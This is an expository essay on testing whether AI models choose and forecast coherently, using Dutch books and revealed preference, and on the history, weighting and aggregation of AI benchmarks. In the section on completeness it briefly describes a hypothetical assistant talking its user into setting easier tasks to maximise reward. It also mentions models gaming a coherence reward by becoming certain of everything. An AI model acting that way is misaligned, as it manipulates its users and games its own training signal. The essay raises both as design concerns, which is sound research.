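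Every model was averse to risk, some nearly four times as much as others. Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk they had chosen, and its choices matched the targets closely. The conditions on preferences allow any of these attitudes, so a saver can't tell from a high consistency score whether a model would invest the money as they would want.

### Dutch books

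A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses someone money whatever happens. To look for one, a tester treats a model's stated probabilities as prices for hypothetical bets. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.4, the tester may buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, at a price of 0.4. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a Dutch book exists exactly when no consistent set of probabilities fits the stated ones.

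*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from forecasts of a share price. A model put the chance of a small fall the next day at 0.4000 and the chance of a small rise at 0.3833, where "small" meant within one standard deviation of the share's recent daily returns. In a separate session, it put the chance of one or the other at 0.8167. The two events can't both happen, so that figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833.

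The tester buys a third of a bet on the fall and a third of a bet on the rise for (0.4000 + 0.3833) / 3 = 0.2611, and sells the model a third of a bet on "either" for 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722. If the price makes a small move, one of the tester's bets pays a third, which covers the third that the tester owes the model. If the price makes a large move, none of the bets pays. Either way, the tester keeps the difference of about 0.011 for a total stake of 1.

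The same number measures how far the answers are from consistency. Raising the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the largest by 0.0111 makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would work.

Andrews and Sarkar ran the test on 15 models, ranging from Claude Fable 5 to small open-weight ones. For each of 100 combinations of share and date, they showed the model the share's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The model answered a question about each event in a separate session, as if the questions had come from different users. A computer then searched for the most profitable set of bets.

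The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, roughly a hundredfold difference. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. But the models ranked in much the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

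The coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. A note from the user mentioning a cup of coffee that morning made the forecasts less coherent, and the worst of the irrelevant notes increased incoherence about tenfold. A news headline about the company also increased incoherence, as did instructions on how to forecast. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, however, nearly all the incoherence disappeared. The model could evidently keep its answers consistent when the questions appeared together, so a coherence score depends on how the questions are asked as well as on the model.

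### Consistent spending

Economists can also test consistency by watching how someone spends a budget as prices change. Suppose Ben has £10 a week for fruit and spends all of it. When apples cost £1 and pears cost £2, he buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When apples cost £2 and pears cost £1, he buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

In the first week, Ben could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for £8, but he spent £10 on 2 apples and 4 pears, which showed that he prefers that basket. In the second week, he could have bought 2 apples and 4 pears for £8, but he turned them down. If he would rather have more fruit than less, no ranking of the baskets fits both choices.

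Ben has violated the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If a buyer's chain of choices shows that basket X is at least as good as basket Y, the buyer violates GARP by choosing Y when X would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a buyer's choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good.

The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how serious the violations are on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, we compare each chosen basket only with those that would have cost at most a fraction e of the budget, and lower e until the contradictions disappear. At e = 0.9, Ben's limit is £9, so the £8 basket he rejected is still within it and the contradiction remains. Once e drops below 0.8, the rejected basket is over the limit in both weeks, and his choices no longer conflict. His CCEI is therefore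 0.8. Under the interpretation in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023), Ben chooses as if he were making the best of an income of only £8.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly chosen prices. The goods were two risky investments in one version, money today and money in a month in another, money for the model and money for a stranger in a third, and meat and tomatoes in a fourth. The researchers ran each version 100 times, and the average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999. People who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

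This result did not hold when the presentation changed slightly. When the prompt gave prices in points per unit instead of units per point, the average scores fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When the model had to pick from a list of 11 options, the averages fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell, but by less.

When Chen and colleagues simulated buyers who chose at random, 99.9% of them violated GARP. But a program can satisfy it with a simple rule, such as always spending half its budget on each good. With Ben's money, it would buy 5 apples and 2.5 pears in the first week, and 2.5 apples and 5 pears in the second. Each basket would cost £12.50 at the other week's prices, which is more than Ben's budget, so the program never rejects a basket it could afford and then buys it later. At any prices, the rule selects the affordable basket with the largest product of the two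 quantities, so the program acts exactly as if its utility were apples × pears.

The program would get a CCEI of 1 every time. It would also score perfectly on Chen and colleagues' second check, which tested whether the model bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose.

The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated from GPT-3.5's original choices imply that it shifted its spending towards whichever good was cheaper, rather than splitting its budget in half. They suspected that when the prices appeared in the less familiar form, it fell back on a "50-50 split", a common phrase in its training data. But a model that always split its points evenly would have scored 1, so an inconsistent habit must have caused the low scores.

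Andrews notes that these tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and that tests with richer settings would detect more inconsistent models. The program would still pass, because it can divide its budget equally among any number of goods and satisfy GARP.

### What a perfect score is worth

The Dutch-book test is just as easy to pass. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150%. Anyone who bet against this forecaster would almost certainly make a fortune, but the forecaster is still perfectly coherent, because a Dutch book has to win whatever happens and these bets would lose if every price did rise by 150%.

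Andrews agrees that coherence isn't enough, and recommends these tests as a complement to other evaluation and training. Checking forecasts against outcomes would expose the absurd forecaster within a day. Coherence tests are useful when there is no accuracy record to check, and Andrews and Sarkar tried theirs on share returns up to ten years ahead. Andrews also describes a stricter test of whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function could explain all of a model's investment choices. A model that states consistent probabilities and spends consistently could still fail this test, because it might not act on its own probabilities. He found no one who had run the stricter test on a language model.

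The correlation of 0.91 with accuracy suggests a bolder use of coherence, as a proxy for accuracy when accuracy can't be measured. Part of the link is mathematical. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better Brier score whatever happens. In the share-price example, adjusting each probability by 0.0111 reduces the total squared error by about 0.0004 in every outcome. But this shows only that a forecaster can improve on its own incoherent answers, not that a more coherent model will forecast more accurately than a less coherent one.

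Some of the correlation could also come from memory, because several of the models were trained on data from after the dates in the test, and a model that remembered the outcomes would look both accurate and coherent. Memory probably didn't matter much, since perfect recall would give a Brier score of 0 and the best model scored 0.197. More likely, models that handle probabilities well tend to be both more accurate and more coherent.

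That explanation would no longer hold if developers trained models directly for coherence. Andrews and Sarkar suggest they could do this by using the guaranteed profit to calculate a training reward. A model could get the reward by thinking through related events before it answers, but also by becoming certain of everything, which would ruin its forecasts. We could no longer infer accuracy from coherence without knowing which of these the model had learned to do.

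Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried this kind of training on small models. It reduced the profit available from bets on a claim and its negation about a hundredfold, but half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration (claims given a probability of 70% should turn out true about 70% of the time) prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy on the task. But at 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested, near-zero incoherence came with near-total confidence on most questions. Dragonevskiy attributes part of the apparent coherence at that size to "confident degeneration". After such training, a coherence score is of little use without a separate check on accuracy.

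Dragonevskiy also proposes defining understanding as freedom from Dutch books. On this definition, a model understands a set of words to a certain degree if no bettor of limited skill can use its answers to guarantee a profit above some small amount. The least skilled bettors can combine only two bets, such as those on a claim and its negation, or on one claim worded two ways. More skilled bettors can combine bets on two premises and the conclusion that follows from them. The definition has degrees because nobody knows a fast general way to check a large set of claims for full coherence.

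It is hard to say that a model understands a claim if its confidence in the claim depends on the asker's tone. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from people who believe a claim and half from people who deny it, and the believers mostly write formally and the deniers casually. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is casual. A bettor can buy a bet on the claim from the model at 0.3, sell it back at 0.7, and make 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind won't fix this inconsistency, because the model has already learned the pattern correctly.

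Resistance to Dutch books is too broad as a definition of understanding, though. No bettor can make a Dutch book against the forecaster who is certain of the 150% rise, so that forecaster would count as understanding the stock market perfectly. A model that gives 50% to every claim and to its negation would be safe from anyone betting on such pairs, but it would know nothing. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, and it is not sufficient for understanding either. A Dutch book against a model is therefore stronger evidence that it lacks understanding than the absence of one is that it understands.

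### Does rationality require expected utility?

These tests assume that a rational agent would pass them, and the usual argument for this is the money pump. Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. A trader could swap her water for coffee, her coffee for tea, and her tea for water, charging a penny each time. She would end up with water again, but three pence poorer.

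Completeness is harder to defend. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two, yet not be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, an extra £100 for choosing one of them would settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't.

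The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given the most extensive money-pump defence of expected utility. He argues for completeness first, then uses it to argue for transitivity, continuity and independence. His case for completeness depends on trades like these. Someone who can't rank staying and leaving starts with the option of staying, and a trader offers to exchange it for leaving. They don't prefer staying, so they may accept. The trader then offers to exchange leaving for staying with £100 less. They can't rank those options either, so they may accept again. If they do, they are back to staying but have lost £100.

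Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, replied that people can avoid this by following a rule against accepting any option worse than one they have already turned down. The person turned down staying on the original terms, so they refuse to stay for £100 less. Sami Petersen later worked out a formal rule of this kind and showed that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

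The disagreement is about whether a rational choice can depend on the past. Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that only the options still ahead should matter. Under Thornley's rule, someone who had earlier turned down the better terms must refuse the last trade, while someone with the same preferences who had never been offered those terms may accept it. This difference looks odd, but a money pump is meant to show that incomplete preferences leave people worse off, and under this rule the only burden is remembering earlier offers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore take the rule as a reason to doubt Gustafsson's principle, and their argument seems stronger. Thornley himself argued only about whether advanced AI systems will meet the conditions, and took no position on whether rationality requires them to.

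Agents may also lack the computing power to be consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical computation produces choices that both maximise the function and meet the conditions for consistency. An agent with such a function can approximately maximise it and sometimes contradict itself, or it can be perfectly consistent and not come close to maximising it. A consistency test would favour the perfectly consistent agent, although the other comes closer to its goal.

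Without limits on the utility function, expected utility theory excludes no behaviour. For example, an agent that never does anything maximises a utility function that gives 1 to doing nothing and 0 to everything else. GARP excludes some behaviour because economists assume that buyers want more of each good. Buchanan and Foster likewise assume that an option's label is irrelevant, though an agent that liked the letter A could choose it every time without contradicting itself. These assumptions are sensible for an assistant that manages someone's savings, but they are judgements about what the assistant should care about, which the theory leaves open.

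Some failures matter more than others. A low score for completeness may not be evidence of a mistake. Tak and colleagues mark a model down for calling two options incomparable, but some of their questions are moral dilemmas, where that may be the most thoughtful answer. Andrews points out that the standard theory also rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people might want in a system that faces real uncertainty. It is much harder to excuse a model that assigns probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to two mutually exclusive events and 0.82 to the chance of either, because those probabilities allow a Dutch book, which is clear evidence of a mistake.

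Designers might even want a system that fails on completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant trying to maximise its total reward across tasks has a reason to talk its user into setting easier ones. They suggest giving an assistant complete preferences about how each task turns out, but none about which tasks it gets. It is not yet clear how to build one at scale. Asked whether it would rather book flights or check tax returns, such an assistant would have no preference to report, and would lose marks on a completeness test.

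## How test scores became a single number for intelligence

Specialists are still the main users of coherence tests. People who want to know which of two AI systems is better usually compare their scores on questions with known answers, and often use a single number that combines scores from many such tests.

Researchers first shared test sets because they had no other way to tell whose method was better. Around 1960, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) describe how two researchers at Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. One method that had scored 78.4% in its inventors' own tests scored 19.6% on the new characters.

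Bill Highleyman, one of the Bell Labs pair, offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He warned that they were an "incomplete" and "temporary standard", but other laboratories adopted them. One of the inventors of the failed method trained it on the writing of 40 people and tested it on the other ten, which was probably the first documented use of separate training and test data.

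### Why funders wanted a score

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of early AI, and for decades it funded people more than projects. In 1963 it gave MIT $2.2 million with few conditions. Its managers often couldn't follow the research they were funding. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) cites a history commissioned by DARPA that describes managers judging a talk by how nervous the speaker seemed and how other grant-holders in the room reacted.

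Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior figure at Bell Labs, said it attracted investors much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had never heard, the program that got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

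His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system that followed hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. The following year, five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won decisively.

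Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) holds that the 1987 result helped cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. Koch and Peterson put the slump first. They say that investors had already lost faith in expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, and that DARPA turned to competitions to see what it was getting for its money. Their order seems more likely, since Sears made his proposal two years before anyone had a result.

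Researchers came to call the arrangement the common task framework. It needs public training data with the correct answers attached, a set of competitors, and a referee who scores their entries. The US standards agency, NIST, was the referee for DARPA. Sceptical officials objected that measurement could not make an impossible task possible, and one researcher complained that the arrangement was like "being in first grade again". But a laboratory could now check its progress every hour instead of twice a year, and an official who knew nothing about speech technology could see who was ahead. Some laboratories took part without DARPA money, so they must have found it useful too.

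The score was crude because it penalized a program equally for mistaking "the" for "a" and "can't" for "can". It still settled a dispute over whether to use rules or statistics, which years of argument had failed to resolve.

Companies later borrowed the format. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. About 40,000 teams entered. The winners reached the target in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, which Netflix never used because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then the company was also streaming films and could see what people actually watched, so it cared less about predicting ratings. The leaderboard had accurately tracked progress in predicting ratings, but it didn't measure how much engineering work each entry would take to put into use.

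### ImageNet and the models it favoured

The ImageNet competition changed AI more than any other. Programs trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs and then had to name the objects in new ones. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's.

Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, had fallen out of favour by then. AlexNet's design closely resembled a network from 1989, but its builders had worked out how to train it on graphics cards, which let them give it 60 million adjustable numbers instead of the older network's roughly 10,000. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the shift to deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, from the following year.

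A good benchmark can help a field overcome its prejudice against a method. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma, and that the field might have taken many more years to accept it without a striking result on a test everyone understood. Sceptics had come to accept the hidden Markov model in much the same way.

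After 2012, though, competition favoured the leading method. Conferences increasingly expected papers to report record scores, so a researcher's safest plan was to make a small improvement to the current leader. Koch and Peterson found that publications on deep learning rose sharply from 2013 while work on other methods did not grow. Early machine learning papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed which methods learned well from little data. Tables of accuracy alone largely replaced those plots. Bigger networks with more data kept scoring higher, and the companies with the most data and computers gained the most influence over the field.

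In the 1960s, AI researchers similarly concentrated on searching many chess moves ahead because it won games, and neglected other problems and approaches.

None of this proves that the field chose badly, since the publication counts would look the same if the other methods were simply worse. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li claim only that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which reason explicitly with probabilities, would have done with the same investment in software, hardware and researchers' time. The winning methods have also sometimes been very useful outside AI. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites the 2024 Nobel Prize for predicting the structures of proteins, which honoured the makers of a system that had far outperformed all previous methods in a long-running benchmark competition.

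### From speech to "general" ability

DARPA's early tasks were narrow and practical. ImageNet was more ambitious, and one of its creators described it as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". In 2018, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) offered a set of English-language tasks as a test of language understanding in general. In a typical task, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE, its harder successor, averaged the scores from eight tasks into one. When a Microsoft model passed the human score in 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

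MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was broader still, with 14,042 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. When Google launched its Gemini models, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and highlighted MMLU, on which it said a model had beaten human experts for the first time.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to inferring a general ability from a finite test. Their title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He wanders through arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots, until he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

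Raji and colleagues looked at how the ImageNet and GLUE teams chose what to include in their benchmarks. The GLUE team asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. The final tasks mostly involved judging single sentences or pairs of sentences. They didn't systematically cover the skills that linguists think understanding requires, such as handling negation or working out what a speaker means from the context.

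ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, an English word database that others had built for another purpose. The categories ranged from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Other researchers found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different images, even for an everyday word like "spice".

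GLUE also mixed two kinds of knowledge. One is knowledge of language, such as how "not" works in English. Such rules are useful in any text, and a test can cover them fairly well. The other is knowledge of the world, such as that a wet road is slippery or that a bank may be closed on a holiday, and the list of such facts is open-ended.

A finite test can still be informative if its items are a fair sample. A pollster can learn a lot about 50 million voters by asking 1,000 of them, because the pollster can draw names at random from a list of voters. No such list exists for the uses of language, so nobody can say whether GLUE's tasks were a fair sample of them. A longer test drawn from the same colleagues' suggestions would have the same problem, so Raji et al. reject adding more tasks as a solution. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined jobs such as transcribing speech. For broader questions,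 they recommend other methods, such as studying a system's errors or building test items around one skill at a time.

Their advice is sound for researchers but less useful to a company that has to pick one assistant for 5,000 employees with different jobs. The company will compare the assistants somehow, and would probably rather have an imperfect general score than none.

### The parallel with IQ tests

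Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether a single score for intelligence makes sense for people. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions pick out pupils with learning difficulties. Schools in Britain later used intelligence tests to divide children between more and less academic schooling. A modern test may contain 15 tasks, including vocabulary, visual puzzles and repeating a string of digits.

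Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare designing intelligence tests with designing benchmarks. Designers of both choose some tasks from an endless supply, decide how much each one counts, and rank the test-takers. Because "intelligent" is praise as well as description, a designer who includes repeating digits but leaves out comforting a patient has made a value judgement.

Their example from AI is computer vision, where naming the objects in a picture became the standard task, although human vision involves much more. This made the choice of labels central to the field. That choice is fairly harmless for dogs and chairs but causes trouble when a system has to label people by gender.

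Defenders of intelligence testing point out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed a hidden factor, g, to account for what the scores have in common. The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham suggest studying g instead of arguing over the word "intelligence", because researchers can calculate g from the scores without deciding which abilities deserve praise. Defenders add that IQ scores predict people's health, education and careers, so the tests must measure something real.

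Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that g covers only the most general level of ability. Psychologists still disagree about how many narrower abilities there are, and some doubt that one set of tests yields the same g as another. Predicting careers still involves a value judgement, since somebody has to decide that careers are worth predicting. The predictions may also be partly self-fulfilling. If schools give high scorers better teaching, the scores will predict success even if the teaching caused most of it.

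The defenders are right that once the tests are fixed, which model got more answers right is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Similarly, if we measured people's height because we needed basketball players, the measurements would be just as accurate. But g, unlike height, depends on which tests we include. A set of nine coding tests and one translation test would produce a "general" factor that mostly reflected coding ability.

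Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think benchmark designers should make their choices openly, and they praise HELM, a benchmark for language models, for doing so. Its creators selected tasks that people might really want a model to do, scored each on several measures, including accuracy, bias and toxicity, and listed what the benchmark left out. They accepted that this makes it harder to name a winner, and that people who need a simple decision may sometimes be right to prefer a single ranking.

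### What would count as general intelligence

The same disagreements appear in attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stated goal of several leading AI companies. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorted the definitions by the choices made in writing them. A definition can combine these choices in almost any way.

| Question | One answer | A rival answer |
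|---|---|---|
| Which achievements count? | Work with economic value | Anything people value, paid or not |
| Must it act in the physical world? | Yes, for example by making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | No, mental tasks are enough |
| Must it work the way a mind does? | Yes, human-like processes matter | No, only results matter |
| Must it be good at everything? | Yes, breadth is the point | No, matching human results is enough |
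| Whose intelligence is the standard? | One person's | That of a firm, or of humanity together |
| Does it include choosing goals? | No, it is the ability to reach any goal | Yes, it includes judging which goals are worthwhile |
| Must we be able to measure it? | Yes, or the definition is useless | No, a definition can come before a test |

Legg and Hutter's measure scores a system by how well it achieves whatever goals its environment rewards. A system that could also question its instructions would be intelligent in a further sense, though people might not want such a system.

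Definitions based on economic value are attractive because they refer to something outside the laboratory. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs machines could do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, and his co-author Michael Bhaskar suggested giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months.

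These tests need weights as much as an exam does. Imagine an economy with eight clerks who earn £20,000 each and two surgeons who earn £200,000 each. A machine that could replace all the clerks would do 80% of the jobs but only 29% of the work by pay, so whether it meets OpenAI's "most" depends on whether we count jobs or pay. Counting by pay also leaves out a parent's unpaid care for a child. Suleyman's test doesn't need weights, but a program could pass it by luck. If it staked everything on each of four fair double-or-nothing bets, it would pass one time in 16.

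People can also agree on what a system does but disagree about whether it qualifies as AGI. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while conceding that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Others consider arithmetic and logic essential. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig never explained why these abilities mattered less than translation or writing code.

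### Turning many scores into one

Leaderboards usually rank models by their average score across tests. Suppose model A scores 90 on a coding test and 50 on a knowledge test, while model B scores 60 and 75. A leads by 70 to 67.5. If someone adds a second knowledge test that duplicates the first, A's average falls to 63.3 and B's rises to 70. B now leads, although neither model has changed and the new test adds no information.

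*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) examines how the choice of tasks affects the ranking of models on SuperGLUE and other benchmarks. Averaging the knowledge tests first, then weighting knowledge and coding equally, would keep a duplicate knowledge test from giving knowledge extra weight. But somebody has to decide which tests belong together, and Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to which other benchmarks will rank models in the same way.

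An average also treats a point on one test as worth the same as a point on another. The researcher Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues cite, objected to this by comparing two popular datasets. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for telling iris species apart, but someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%.

We could ignore the scores and use only the order in which models finish on each test. Combining these rankings is like counting ranked votes in an election, and it has the same problems. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that the more varied a benchmark's tasks are, the more sensitive its ranking must be to changes that should be irrelevant. Adding weak models to popular benchmarks can even change the order of the top models.

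This can happen with A and B. If each model gets a point for every rival it beats on each of the two original tests, they tie with one point each. Adding a weak model that scores 30 in coding and 60 in knowledge breaks the tie. B beats it on both tests but A beats it only in coding, so B wins by three points to two.

### Weights from a game

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed a method that is unaffected by duplicates. They treat evaluation as a game between two players. One chooses a model, or a mix of models, to get high scores, and the other chooses a test, or a mix of tests, to keep those scores low. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mix, and the second player's mix gives the weights for the tests. The researchers call the method Nash averaging because this kind of equilibrium is named after the mathematician John Nash.

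For A and B, the second player ends up with 5/11 coding and 6/11 knowledge:

A's score is 90 × 5/11 + 50 × 6/11 = 68.2.

B's score is 60 × 5/11 + 75 × 6/11 = 68.2.

With any other mix, the first player could get a higher score by picking one of the models. Under equal weights, for example, A would score 70. If we add the duplicate knowledge test, the two copies split the 6/11 weight and both models still score 68.2. The result is a tie, which is sensible, because one model is better at coding, the other knows more, and we can't tell from the scores alone which of these matters.

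Balduzzi and colleagues also apply the idea to contests between models. Suppose A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If we enter C twice and take a plain average of the results, B ranks first because it beats both copies of C. Nash averaging halves the weight of each copy and rates all the models equal.

The researchers then reanalysed published results for 20 players on 54 Atari video games. Most were learning programs, but they also included a human and a program that pressed buttons at random. The best programs were ahead of the human by the plain average, but the human tied with them for first place under Nash averaging. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection had too many games that suited the programs of the day and too few that tested distinctively human skills.

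However, the weights depend on which models take part. Suppose a new model, D, scores 95 in coding and 80 in knowledge. The first player will always choose D, so the second player puts all the weight on knowledge, D's weaker test. Coding no longer counts, so B beats A by 75 to 50, which breaks their tie. Adding a model worse than both A and B on both tests would have left the weights and the tie unchanged.

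Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes the choice of weights away from users, who may have good reasons to prefer others. A software company, for example, has no use for a ranking that ignores coding. The researchers also show that a slight change in the data can change the weights sharply, which matters in practice because no two real knowledge tests are exact copies. Nash averaging is most useful as a check on a leaderboard. If the leader's advantage disappears under Nash averaging, it may have come from the choice of tests.

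### Estimating a hidden ability

Averages need every model to take every test, and this rarely happens. Old tests become too easy and developers stop reporting them, while old models are too weak to register on new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on a common scale. They assume that

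score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α_b, sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and is lower for a benchmark whose questions range widely in difficulty. Psychologists use a similar approach, item response theory, to compare people who have taken different exams.

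Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Their reference benchmark is WinoGrande, a test of common sense, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula gives GPT-4 a score of about 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 about 93%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would get about 3% and GPT-5 about 65%. The same difference in capability can therefore produce a much larger gap in scores on one test than on another.

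Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that were never given the same test can still be compared if a chain of other models and tests connects them. The link is weaker for the newest and hardest benchmarks because nearly every model scores close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. The researchers therefore suspect that they have overestimated how difficult these benchmarks are.

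Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single capability is a simplification. The formula still fits fairly well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. That figure comes from the same scores the researchers used to fit the formula, so it shows that one number per model summarizes those scores well, but not that it would predict scores on a new test equally well.

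Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies were aiming at different things. A buyer who looked only at the overall capability score would miss these differences.

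The method also does not solve the problem of duplicate tests. It chooses the capability estimates that minimize the total error across all the scores, so adding a second copy of a knowledge test counts that test's errors twice and makes each model's estimate depend more on its knowledge.

### Today's composite indices

The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, explains how the index works. The index covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (those that require a series of actions), knowledge and writing. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. For each benchmark, the index takes a model's best result across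 different settings, such as how long it may think, so a model tested in more settings has more chances of a high score.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a rival, the Intelligence Index. In November 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44. The 21-point gap is large, but the total doesn't show which tests it comes from, so someone choosing a model for a particular job would need to see the separate results.

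Composite indices tend to agree. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares Epoch's index with a measure built from different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The audit in *Frontier Lag* used Epoch's index for its main analysis and the Intelligence Index as an alternative for the 55% of papers where that was possible. Its first two results kept the same direction.

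This is good evidence that the indices can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that they rank the leading models correctly. When a comparison includes models from several years of rapid progress, almost any sensible test will score the recent ones above the old ones, and this alone produces a high correlation. Two indices could correlate highly and still rank a different model first among this month's three best.

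### Is there a general factor?

If one number summarises a model's scores so well, models might have one underlying ability, a machine version of Spearman's g. Some researchers have looked for it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by José Hernández-Orallo and others that applied factor analysis, the statistical method psychologists use to find g, to the results of AI systems.

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests and looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could have produced them. If one quantity is enough, a single shared cause is a possible explanation, but critics of g have long pointed out that it isn't the only one. If there were 100 small, unrelated skills and each test drew on 60 of them, any two tests would share at least 20. People who did well on one test would then tend to do well on the other, even though nobody had any general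 ability.

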